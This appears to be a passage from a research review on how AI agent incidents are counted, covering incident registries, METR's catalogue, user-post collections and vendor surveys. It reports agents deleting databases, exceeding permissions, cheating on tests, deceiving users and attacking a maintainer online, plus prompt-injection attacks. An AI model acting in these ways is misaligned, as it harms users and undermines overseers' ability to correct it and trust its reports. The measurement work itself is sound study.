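Giving an agent its own account makes measurement better, but it can lead to the opposite mistake. If the manager tells the agent to pay the wrong firm and it obeys, the bank will still log the payment under the agent's account. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent may carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, and that whether this counts as a security incident depends on which threats the system's designers considered. Anyone who counts every harmful act under an agent's account as an agent failure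 will include some that were the user's fault.

Delegation adds places where an error could start. Suppose the manager asks a planning agent to settle the month's bills, and it hands the plumber's invoice to a payment agent. If the payment goes to the wrong account, the error could have come from the manager, the invoice, the planning agent's summary, a faulty message between the two agents or the payment agent itself. The bank's log records only the payment agent. To find the source, an investigator needs to know what the agents passed to each other and under whose authority each agent made each call.

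Credentials can also outlast the run in which an agent used them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists access tokens among the places where a compromise can persist. Kumar and colleagues record a 2026 case in which somebody used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, to publish an unauthorized version of a package. A valid token lets its holder publish but doesn't prove who the holder is. If an attacker steals a token through an agent and uses it a week later, the agent's trajectory will contain only the theft, because the agent took no part in the harmful act.

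Pustozerova and colleagues cite no documented case in which investigators blamed a person for something an agent had done. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because an uncorrected one would appear in the records as an ordinary human error.

### Several agents: one incident or hundreds

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a fault can travel with it. All 18 multi-agent attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues spread from agent to agent. This is partly true by definition, because the reviewers classed an attack as multi-agent only if interaction between agents was central to it. Agents that never exchange messages can also share a fault if they read from the same memory or use the same tool.

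Suppose a false supplier record enters a memory that 200 agents share. Forty of the agents use the record and make 55 wrong payments in total, and 30 firms lose money. A report could give any of these numbers as the size of the problem.

| What is counted (invented example) | Total |
|---|---|
| Original faults | 1 |
| Firms that lost money | 30 |
| Agents that made a wrong payment | 40 |
| Wrong payments | 55 |
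| Agents that read the false record | 200 |

An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the number of faults, while an insurer needs the number of firms affected and their losses. Kumar and colleagues' registry gives each event or campaign one record, however many people it affects. One record covers a research demonstration that ran outside code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and another covers a demonstration with more than 30,000 genuine downloads. Each counts the same in the registry's totals as an event with one victim. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could likewise be counted as one event or by the number of agents involved. The evaluation organisation METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part.

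The opposite problem occurs if each of the 30 firms reports its own loss. A database may then end up with 30 incidents and no sign that they share a cause. Somebody with access to the common memory would have to connect them.

Analysts could treat most chat conversations as separate, but the 55 wrong payments are not independent evidence of how reliable the agents are. If no false record enters the memory next year, the count could fall to zero without the agents becoming any more reliable. Treating the payments as independent would also make the margin of error far too narrow.

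Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every model performs as expected and the failure comes from how the models interact. Anyone who counts failures by model would have to leave out such incidents or arbitrarily assign each one to a single model.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while working for its own user. No outsider had planted an instruction, so a count of attacks would not include this event. Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding task the user had given it.

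Such events make up a large part of the known harm. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them caused realized harm. Many of these involve physical machines without generative AI. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, 38 are failures without an attacker, and 34 of those caused realized harm. That is 42% of the 81 cases of realized harm in this group. The percentage covers only cases that became public. It could be too high for agents in general, because a deleted database is harder to overlook than a stolen file, or too low, because a company may fix an embarrassing mistake by its own agent without telling anyone.

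Many security tests miss harms that agents cause without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case depends on an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass all of them and still delete its user's database by mistake.

These failures are also harder to detect automatically. A filter can look for suspicious instructions in an email, but here there are none. The request is genuine, the credentials are valid and the agent has permission to do what it does. Someone who wants to count such failures has to start from their results, such as missing files or reversed payments, and work back to the agent.

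## Registries of publicly disclosed agent incidents

Several groups collect published accounts of agent failures, from security advisories to screenshots on social media. Their lists are a starting point for counting failures. They show that particular failures have happened and often explain how. But the maintainers don't know how many agent runs took place over the same period, so the lists can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

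### How an event enters the Agent Incident Registry

To build the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues first searched 17 source channels, including existing incident databases, security advisories, disclosures by vendors and independent researchers, academic demonstrations, press reports and court records. This produced 602 candidates. They then used shared sources, quotations, dates and similar titles to find candidates that described the same event, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

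Each record needs at least one source that the team has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or vulnerability. The team quarantines another 52 leads that had no retrievable source and excludes them from every statistic. Enkrypt AI calls the registry "verified" on its public search website, *Agent Incident Registry*, but uses the word in a narrow sense. A quotation proves that somebody made a claim, but Kumar and colleagues state that it doesn't validate every detail, and 30 of the records rest on secondary reports.

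The scope extends beyond language-model agents to physical machines that act autonomously. It is narrower than that of the general databases because it excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and jailbreaks that produce only text. These exclusions rule out most of the fraud incidents that make up much of the AI Incident Database.

A record can represent an event, a campaign, a co-ordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. If researchers disclose a vulnerability and criminals exploit it months later, the curator creates a second record only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about whether harm occurred.

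The curator then codes who or what acted. In 380 records an AI system or machine took the consequential action, and in 69 it was the target. In another 36, a person acted on the system's output, which is the usual pattern of harm with chat-based systems. The last two involve only a response that someone elicited from a model. Of the 36 records in which a person acted, 31 involve realized harm, the highest share of any group, so counting them as agents' actions would make agents look more harmful than the records show.

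### Harm depends on how the event became public

A separate field records how each event came to light. It has four categories: an attack or attempt observed in the wild, a failure that no attacker triggered, a responsible disclosure (a researcher or vendor reports a weakness in a product) and a research demonstration. These categories almost completely separate the events that caused realized harm from those that did not.

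| Route to publication | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The overall figure of 38% is an average of very high and very low shares, so it depends mainly on how many records came by each route. If security researchers published another 200 weaknesses next year, none of which had harmed anyone, and nothing else changed, the share would fall from 38% to 27% without any agent becoming safer. The share would rise if researchers stopped publishing while reports from the field continued.

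The same problem affects the figure that looks most relevant to AI agents. Kumar and colleagues narrowed the registry to the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and found realized harm in 81 of them (24%). Harm occurred in 78 of the 94 field events, but in only three of the 242 responsible disclosures and demonstrations. The 24% is therefore close to the share of field events among the 336 records, which is 28%.

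The 24% is a share of the events that somebody published and the team found, so it doesn't measure an agent's chance of harming someone or the share of all agent failures that cause harm. The registry omits agents that work correctly and failures that their owners repair without disclosing them. According to the Enkrypt AI website, the counts reflect who publishes, "not who gets attacked". The site still lists measuring trends as one use for researchers, but Kumar and colleagues caution that changes from year to year describe only the make-up of the collection.

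### Does harm rise with autonomy?

The registry also records how independently the AI system acted in each event. EchoLeak counts as an assistant event because Copilot was answering a user's question. In an approval-gated event, a person had to confirm a consequential action or a connection to a tool. Semi-autonomous agents, such as Replit's, carry out a user's task without approval for each step. The highest level is full autonomy, as with the Remoteli bot, which chose and published posts in a continuous loop without anyone approving them.

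Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, realized harm occurred in 8% of those involving assistants or approval-gated systems, 24% of those involving semi-autonomous systems and 54% of those involving fully autonomous ones. This looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The table below breaks the figures down by route, where "field events" are attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and "researchers' reports" are disclosures and demonstrations.

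| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| With realized harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Field events | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 52 (31%) | 33 (56%) |
| Field events with realized harm | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' reports with realized harm | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |

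The share of field events rises almost exactly in step with the share of realized harm. At every level of autonomy, harm is common in field events and rare in researchers' reports. Most of the apparent effect of autonomy therefore arises because the records on assistants are mainly researchers' reports, while those on fully autonomous systems are mainly field events.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of routes. The shares were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, so they did not rise steadily with autonomy. These figures are fragile because the approval-gated estimate depends on groups of one or two field events.

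Holding the mix of routes fixed can also correct too much. If autonomy makes agents cause more harm in use, it will also bring more of their events into the registry through the field, so the correction would remove part of autonomy's effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe the recalculation as a check on the collection, not as a causal adjustment. The registry is consistent with autonomy having a large effect or none. Distinguishing between the two would require the number of runs at each level of autonomy, or at least a comparison of similar systems doing similar work.

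### How much the sources and labels matter

Ten websites account for half of the 336 records. The largest, the independent security-research site embracethered.com, accounts for 75, none of which involves realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%. Excluding all ten raises it to 40% (67 of 166 records). Excluding each of the ten in turn gives shares between 23% and 31%.

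These estimates show how far a few prolific publishers can move the result, though none is better than the original. They also show why an ordinary margin of error is too narrow. Treating every record as independent gives a 95% interval of 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole websites instead of single records, the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. The wider interval still covers only uncertainty within the collection and leaves out events that nobody published.

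The labels are also uncertain. One curator assigned or settled all the initial labels, and a second person then checked every record with those labels in view. This can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether two people working separately would have agreed, so Kumar and colleagues report no measure of agreement. They flagged 113 records as debatable on who acted. As coded, 33% of the records in which an AI system or machine acted involve realized harm, but this share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

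Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge that this conflict of interest bears on what they collected and how they coded it. Such a company benefits if agents seem dangerous. The strict rule for realized harm works against that interest, because it leaves 303 of the 487 records without documented harm to a real party. Still, readers have to trust a small team's judgement on hundreds of cases, and a planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when the team froze the data.

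Many of the fields most important for agents are also nearly empty. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the level of tool access is "unknown" in every record. These gaps come largely from the published accounts, which rarely describe an agent's permissions in enough detail. The registry has no field for the country of an event, and the team searched in English.

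The registry is more useful for finding cases and checking what safety tests leave out than for estimating incident rates. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the test cases in InjecAgent and found that InjecAgent covered only three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. Finding such gaps doesn't require an incident rate, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a test is missing something.

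### METR's catalogue of agents acting against their users

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only events in which an agent deliberately took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. An agent that deletes a database because it misunderstood an instruction doesn't qualify. This definition of "incident" is narrower than the OECD's because it requires the agent to act deliberately, but broader because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. The catalogue contained 44 incidents in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the attack in July.

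The incidents come from three sources:

- METR selected 18 from its own tests of models' capabilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.
- An AI agent searched public documents and found 24, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post.
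- Companies that took part in a METR risk assessment in February and March 2026 shared two anonymously.

The number of public cases from each developer depends on how much it publishes about its agents' misconduct, so Anthropic's share isn't evidence that its agents misbehave more. METR ran its own tests and could in principle count the runs, but its cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct either because of how they were selected.

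METR grades each incident on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and "deception" measures what it did to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, defined by the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing or reliably discover it. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, so the model scored its own behaviour in those cases.

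Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. This is partly a result of how METR found them, because an agent that had successfully erased its traces would be less likely to appear in a system card or a reviewed test. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

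Companies appear to hold far more material on incidents than they publish. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a September 2026 Axios report that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. The claim is second-hand, and some of the episodes may turn out to be harmless or duplicates, so the figure cannot serve as a count of incidents. It does suggest that any given incident is unlikely to be disclosed, and that a registry with a few hundred entries covers only a small part of what developers see.

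### Incidents collected from users' posts

Users also publish evidence when they post screenshots of an agent misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected such posts from X for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developers or users. It also included behaviour that could precede scheming, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

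Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the search terms returned 3,391,950 posts with an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of these. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event and excluding experiments left 698 incidents.

Nearly three quarters of these, 516, scored exactly 5. At that level, the evidence looks more like scheming than an ordinary error, but it may be partial, minor or of doubtful credibility. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it.

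To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is a good result, but the test was small, and the researchers chose Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on the same 52 posts, which tends to overstate the winner's agreement with the experts. They had also picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, whereas only about one post in 200 in the full collection scored 5 or more. Because real cases are so rare, wrongly passing even one irrelevant post in 400 would make about half of the 895 posts false positives.

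Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7 over the same period, so growing discussion of the subject doesn't account for the whole rise. But post counts don't measure how much people used agents. Several new coding models and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, appeared during these months. If X users ran three times as many agent tasks in March as in October, that would explain the rest of the increase without any change in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use, different reporting habits and changes in the models could each explain the trend.

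Later figures also make it harder to conclude that incidents are growing steadily. The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which collects posts from X in a similar way. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far. July's total was close to the 319 of February and March, and June's was only about half of that, though this comparison assumes that the method has stayed the same. The rise in July may also reflect increased attention, because the Hugging Face attack became news that month.

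Some of the 698 incidents are not agent failures, and most did little damage. In one, Grok told a user for months about a review queue that didn't exist, which requires no tools. Where agents caused serious losses, Shaffer Shane and colleagues often could not establish that scheming was the cause. A Google coding agent erased a user's entire drive when told to clear a cache, possibly through a simple misunderstanding. An agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that sum, which looks more like gullibility than a hidden goal.

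A broader definition produces a much larger total. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and notes that these are reports, not verified events. A language model sorted them and rated their severity. It rated 41% as involving no real damage, 38% as a recoverable loss, and 3.4% (121 reports) as irreversible or critical harm. About four fifths of the reports therefore describe misbehaviour that did the user little harm, and counting only significant and severe cases would reduce the total to 739.

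Collections of posts miss incidents that users don't notice or that their employers forbid them to share. They also overrepresent software developers, who use agents heavily and know how to read their logs. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* instead publishes agent activity that investigators find on the open internet. One entry from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers through a web-scanning service. The model and operator are unknown. Investigators can see such behaviour without the user's co-operation, but they may not learn whose agent it was or what it had permission to do.

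### Agent events in the general databases

The general databases also contain agent events, but their editors and software group them inconsistently. On the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about its cybersecurity tests appears as three incidents, one for each model that broke into a real company's systems. Each has 16 reports attached. Unsanctioned actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute appear as a single incident. An espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets is one incident, and so is an unauthorized $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent.

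These choices are defensible, but they make the database's total a poor measure of what agents have done. Adding it to the totals of the specialist collections would also count some incidents twice. The attack on the matplotlib volunteer and the erased drive, for example, appear both in the posts from X and in the AI Incident Database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, so the overlap may be limited to cases dramatic enough to attract wide attention.

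The OECD's automated monitor can label a survey as an incident. In May 2025, the identity-security company SailPoint published a survey in which 80% of companies reported unintended actions by their AI agents. The OECD entry *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption* groups eight articles from that week, most of them about the survey, and is labelled an "AI incident". Another entry, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns*, is based on the same figure but is labelled a hazard, with the explanation that "no actual incident is described".

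The disagreement begins in the labels for individual articles. In the entry labelled an incident, the monitor's language models classed four of the eight articles as incidents, two as hazards and two as background information. SailPoint's announcement appears under the same headline on several news sites, but the models labelled it an incident at 01net and a hazard at the Eagle-Tribune, where they found no report of actual harm. A small difference in the text of the two pages could explain this, or the models may be unreliable on borderline cases. The monitor's combined total counts one survey as two entries, and neither refers to a particular event at a particular company.

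A registry can also record many incidents as one entry. The OECD monitor's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, which covers nearly 700 cases. A survey of unnamed companies therefore adds more to the monitor's total than hundreds of separate reports with screenshots.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. For agents, this holds only if the entries are events in which someone was harmed. Including surveys, warnings and demonstrations can raise the total above the number of documented harmful events, and then it is no longer a lower bound. If the published accounts are accurate, the Agent Incident Registry's 81 cases of realized harm by generative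 AI systems are a safer lower bound, because the registry requires each case to have a source and a real party who suffered the consequences.

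## Surveys of organisations that run agents

Surveys can uncover incidents that never became public, because people may admit anonymously what their employer would not announce. Unlike the registries, they also have a known number of respondents. But the share of organisations reporting an agent incident ranges from one in five to nearly all across surveys, and companies that sell related products paid for most of them.

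The lowest figure comes from *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* by NeuralTrust, which sells security software for agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, ran two surveys for other vendors and published them as *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) and *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Help Net Security covered SailPoint's 2025 survey in *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* and one by the security company Trellix in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. ServiceNow, a business-software company, polled security leaders in the UK, according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, and in India, according to NDTV Profit. Two more surveys come from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents' connections, and Economist Enterprise (2026), which had support from the data-security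 company Rubrik.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Event counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders | Aug–Sept 2025 | A security incident related to AI agents, at any time | 19.5% |
| Zenity, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 445 IT and security professionals | Sept and Nov 2025 | A security incident involving an AI agent, past year | 47% |
| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | A security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow, past year | 65% |
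| SailPoint | Technology professionals | Published May 2025 | Unintended actions by AI agents | 80% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives | Published by Feb 2026 | A security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, UK | Cybersecurity leaders | 2026 | An agent-related security incident, past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, India | 500 security leaders | 2026 | An agent-related security incident, past year | 92% |
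| Trellix | 600 heads of security | 2026 | An insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system, past year | 95% |
| Rubrik, with Economist Enterprise | Over 800 people | Published June 2026 | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

NeuralTrust asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" The other rows use the sponsor's or the press's description of the event, which may differ from the wording respondents saw.

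### Why the figures differ

Gravitee's 88% includes organisations that only suspected an incident. A security team that investigated a strange login and traced it to an employee on holiday could truthfully answer yes. ServiceNow's 88% for the UK measures something different.

SailPoint's survey counted unintended actions by agents, many of which would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident because nobody suffers harm. Of the respondents, 39% reported that agents had accessed unauthorized systems, and 31% that agents had shared data inappropriately. The 23% who reported that someone had tricked their agents into revealing credentials described something closer to what most people would call a security incident.

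Trellix's figure concerns insider incidents, in which the harm comes from someone or something with legitimate access. Of the 600 companies surveyed, 587 had an insider incident of some kind, so the share with a link to AI was almost certain to be high. Security MEA's *AI Becomes a Rising Insider Threat, Gurucul Reports 90% Firm Impact* describes another survey in which 90% of organisations had at least one insider incident. The breakdown of incidents by cause is more informative than the 95%. On average, Trellix's respondents attributed 43% of incidents to careless or accidental actions by people, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to AI or autonomous systems. None of these figures measures how serious the incidents were.

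Respondents also disagree about what an agent is. SailPoint defines one as any autonomous system that perceives, decides and acts to achieve a goal, which is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner. After another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance said that respondents' answers about how many agents their organisations run showed confusion over what counts as an autonomous AI agent. In ServiceNow's UK survey, 38% of firms reported running 1,000 or more agents, but some may have counted every automated process.

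Of the organisations NeuralTrust surveyed, 46% had not started adopting agents, 40% were running pilots and 14% had agents in production or were scaling them. Across the whole sample, 32 organisations (19.5%) reported an incident. If all 32 were among the 54% that had at least started, about 36% of organisations with agents reported one. NeuralTrust's summary gives the share that "have implemented or are scaling" agents as 72%, which contradicts its adoption results.

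Every sponsor has a commercial interest in the problem it measured. Zenity and Token Security each paid for a survey and helped write its questions, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts collected and interpreted the answers. A sponsor can raise a figure without falsifying anything by asking a broad question. But commercial interest can't explain all of the difference between the surveys' figures, because NeuralTrust has the same interest and reported the lowest figure.

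The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the publicity. NeuralTrust asked what a significant incident *could* cost, and 40% of respondents estimated $1 million to $10 million. In its press release, NeuralTrust (2025) attributed these estimates to "affected enterprises" and called the incidents breaches. A reader would think that 40% of the companies with an incident lost that much, but the survey contains no data on actual losses.

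### Two surveys in one week

The Cloud Security Alliance released the Zenity report on 15 April 2026 and the Token Security report on 20 April. Both surveys were online and covered IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. The Zenity report found that 47% had experienced an incident, and the Token Security report found that 65% had. Readers might mistake this difference for a rapid rise in incidents.

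The gap of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With random samples of these sizes, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 25 points. But neither press release describes random sampling, so the two surveys may have attracted different kinds of respondents.

The two figures also cover different events. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) defines the 47% as organisations that had a security incident involving an AI agent. For the 65%, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post on Token Security's website, adds "or autonomous workflow". A firm whose scheduled script deleted files could answer yes to the second question and no to the first. Infosecurity Magazine then described the 65% as organisations with a cybersecurity incident that occurred because of AI agents, which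 omits the workflows and presents agents as the cause of the incidents rather than as involved in them.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. Simko first applies these figures only to organisations that had an incident, but later writes that one in three enterprises reports financial losses, as if the 35% covered all respondents. If the first description is right, about 23% of all respondents reported financial losses (35% of the 65% that had an incident).

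Every respondent who reported an incident also reported a material impact on the business. That would be unusual for security incidents in general, so respondents may have left out events that did no damage. If so, the 65% is closer to a count of realized harm than most of the other figures. Alternatively, the list of answers may have encouraged respondents to choose an impact.

The Zenity survey's results depend heavily on how vague answers are treated. In the survey, 53% of organisations reported that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes", and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". In an example from Zenity (2026), a purchasing agent that should only compare suppliers sends one of them a request for a quote, which breaks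 a rule but may cause the firm no loss.

### An official survey for comparison

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a much stronger design. Interviewers contacted a random sample of businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and 2,112 took part. Analysts weighted the answers to match the UK business population. In the previous 12 months, 43% of businesses had identified a cyber security breach or attack of any kind, most often phishing. The share was 42% among businesses with fewer than 10 employees and 69% among those with at least 250.

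This difference matters because most agent surveys concentrate on large firms. Trellix's respondents all worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. A large organisation has more people and systems that can cause an incident, and usually more staff who would notice one. It can therefore have a higher chance of at least one incident even if each employee or agent is no more dangerous than at a smaller firm.

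ServiceNow's figure for agents alone (88%) is higher than DSIT's figure for all breaches and attacks at large businesses (69%). This may be partly because some agent mistakes may not count as breaches, and because ServiceNow's survey is more recent. ServiceNow's firms were also unusually heavy users of agents, with about nine in ten running at least 100 agents. In DSIT's sample, only 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. It is therefore misleading to describe ServiceNow's result as "88% of UK firms".

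In its technical report, DSIT warns against comparing its current survey series with government surveys from 2012 to 2015, which used self-selecting online samples weighted towards large businesses. Most agent surveys are closer to that older design. DSIT also says its own figures may be too low, because businesses can report only the incidents they detect and those with serious incidents may decline to take part. Vendor surveys have the same problems, so they don't necessarily overstate incidents.

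DSIT's AI questions cover use and risk management, so the survey provides a comparison of methods but no rate of agent incidents. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that security specialists questioned whether the government's approach matches the scale of AI-driven threats.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on cases instead of questionnaires. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, it covers more than 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to November 2025. The AI findings IT Brew describes concern employees' use of unapproved AI accounts and criminals' use of AI to prepare attacks, not how often a company's own agents cause harm.

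### At least one incident in a year

The share of organisations with at least one incident would be a weak measure even with honest answers and perfect detection, because it counts an organisation with one trivial incident the same as one with 50 serious ones.

A simple model makes the loss of information visible. Suppose that incidents occur independently and that every organisation expects the same number, *λ*, in a year. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is *e*^−*λ*. The share *P* with at least one, and the expected number implied by that share, are

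*P* = 1 − *e*^−*λ* and *λ* = −ln(1 − *P*)

A share of 47% corresponds to about 0.63 incidents per organisation, 65% to 1.05 and 88% to 2.12. The rise from 65% to 88% is only slightly larger in percentage points than the rise from 47% to 65%, but it represents two and a half times as many additional incidents. Near 100%, a tiny change in the share can result from a large change in the number of incidents or from a few careless answers.

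The model also helps test whether rising use of agents could explain the gap between the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys. Their one-year windows overlap by eight to ten months, so the extra 0.42 incidents per organisation would have to fall in the two to four months that only the later survey covers. Incidents in those months would have to occur at at least two to four times the average rate of the earlier year. Such growth is possible, but the broader question is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

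The share also saturates as organisations add agents. In the invented example below, each agent causes either 0.01 or 0.005 incidents a year.

| Agents per organisation | Share with an incident, at 0.01 per agent | Share with an incident, at 0.005 per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.3% |

For organisations with 1,000 agents, halving the risk of each agent changes the survey result by less than one percentage point. The same survey result can also reflect different risks per agent, depending on how many agents a firm runs. If ServiceNow's 88% corresponds to 2.12 incidents per firm, the rate is one incident a year for every 47 agents at a firm that runs 100, and one for every 472 at a firm that runs 1,000.

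Real organisations don't fit the Poisson model well, because a small number of businesses suffer a large share of the crimes. DSIT found that 19% of businesses had been victims of cyber crime, a narrower category than breaches and attacks. Under the model, that share implies 0.21 crimes per business and an average of 1.1 per victim. The victims reported a median of three and a mean of 19, which works out to about 3.6 crimes per business, or 17 times the model's figure.

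If agent incidents cluster similarly, the Poisson figures are minimums for the average number of incidents per organisation. Asking organisations how many incidents occurred and how many agents were running would remove much of the need for the model.

### Correcting for wrong answers

Some respondents will answer yes without having had an incident, and others will answer no because they missed one. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct prevalence estimates using a test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out).

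In a survey, sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of organisations with an incident that answer yes. Specificity (*Sp*) is the share without one that answer no. If the true share with an incident is *π*, the observed share *P* combines correct and false yeses:

*P* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*π* = (*P* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

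The table applies it to the 65% figure from the Token Security survey. The error rates are illustrative because no published check of these surveys provides real ones.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share implied by an observed 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 92% |

In the first row, four in ten organisations without an incident wrongly report one, perhaps because they count suspicions or ordinary software failures. In the last row, false reports are rare, but three in ten organisations with an incident miss it. The same survey result could therefore mean that half of organisations have had an incident or that nearly all have.

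Different error rates alone could produce the whole gap between the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. If 46% of each group had really had an agent incident and sensitivity was 0.9 in both surveys, a specificity of 0.9 would give an observed share of 47%, and a specificity of 0.57 would give 65%. A question that includes autonomous workflows could lower specificity because some respondents would answer yes about software that isn't an agent.

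To measure the error rates, researchers would need to compare a sample of answers with detailed evidence from the same organisations. The correction also can't fix a biased sample. If firms that had an incident are more likely to answer a questionnaire about agent security, the estimate will be too high even if every answer is correct.

### What respondents cannot see

Check Point, a security company, let survey respondents say they didn't know whether they had had an incident. IT Brew reports that 54% of the 1,042 IT and security professionals surveyed had experienced an AI-related security incident, while 24% could not confirm whether they had because they lacked visibility. If all the other answers are right, the true share in the sample is between 54% and 78%, depending on how many of the uncertain organisations had an incident. Excluding the uncertain respondents gives 71%, but this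 assumes that they had incidents at the same rate as the rest.

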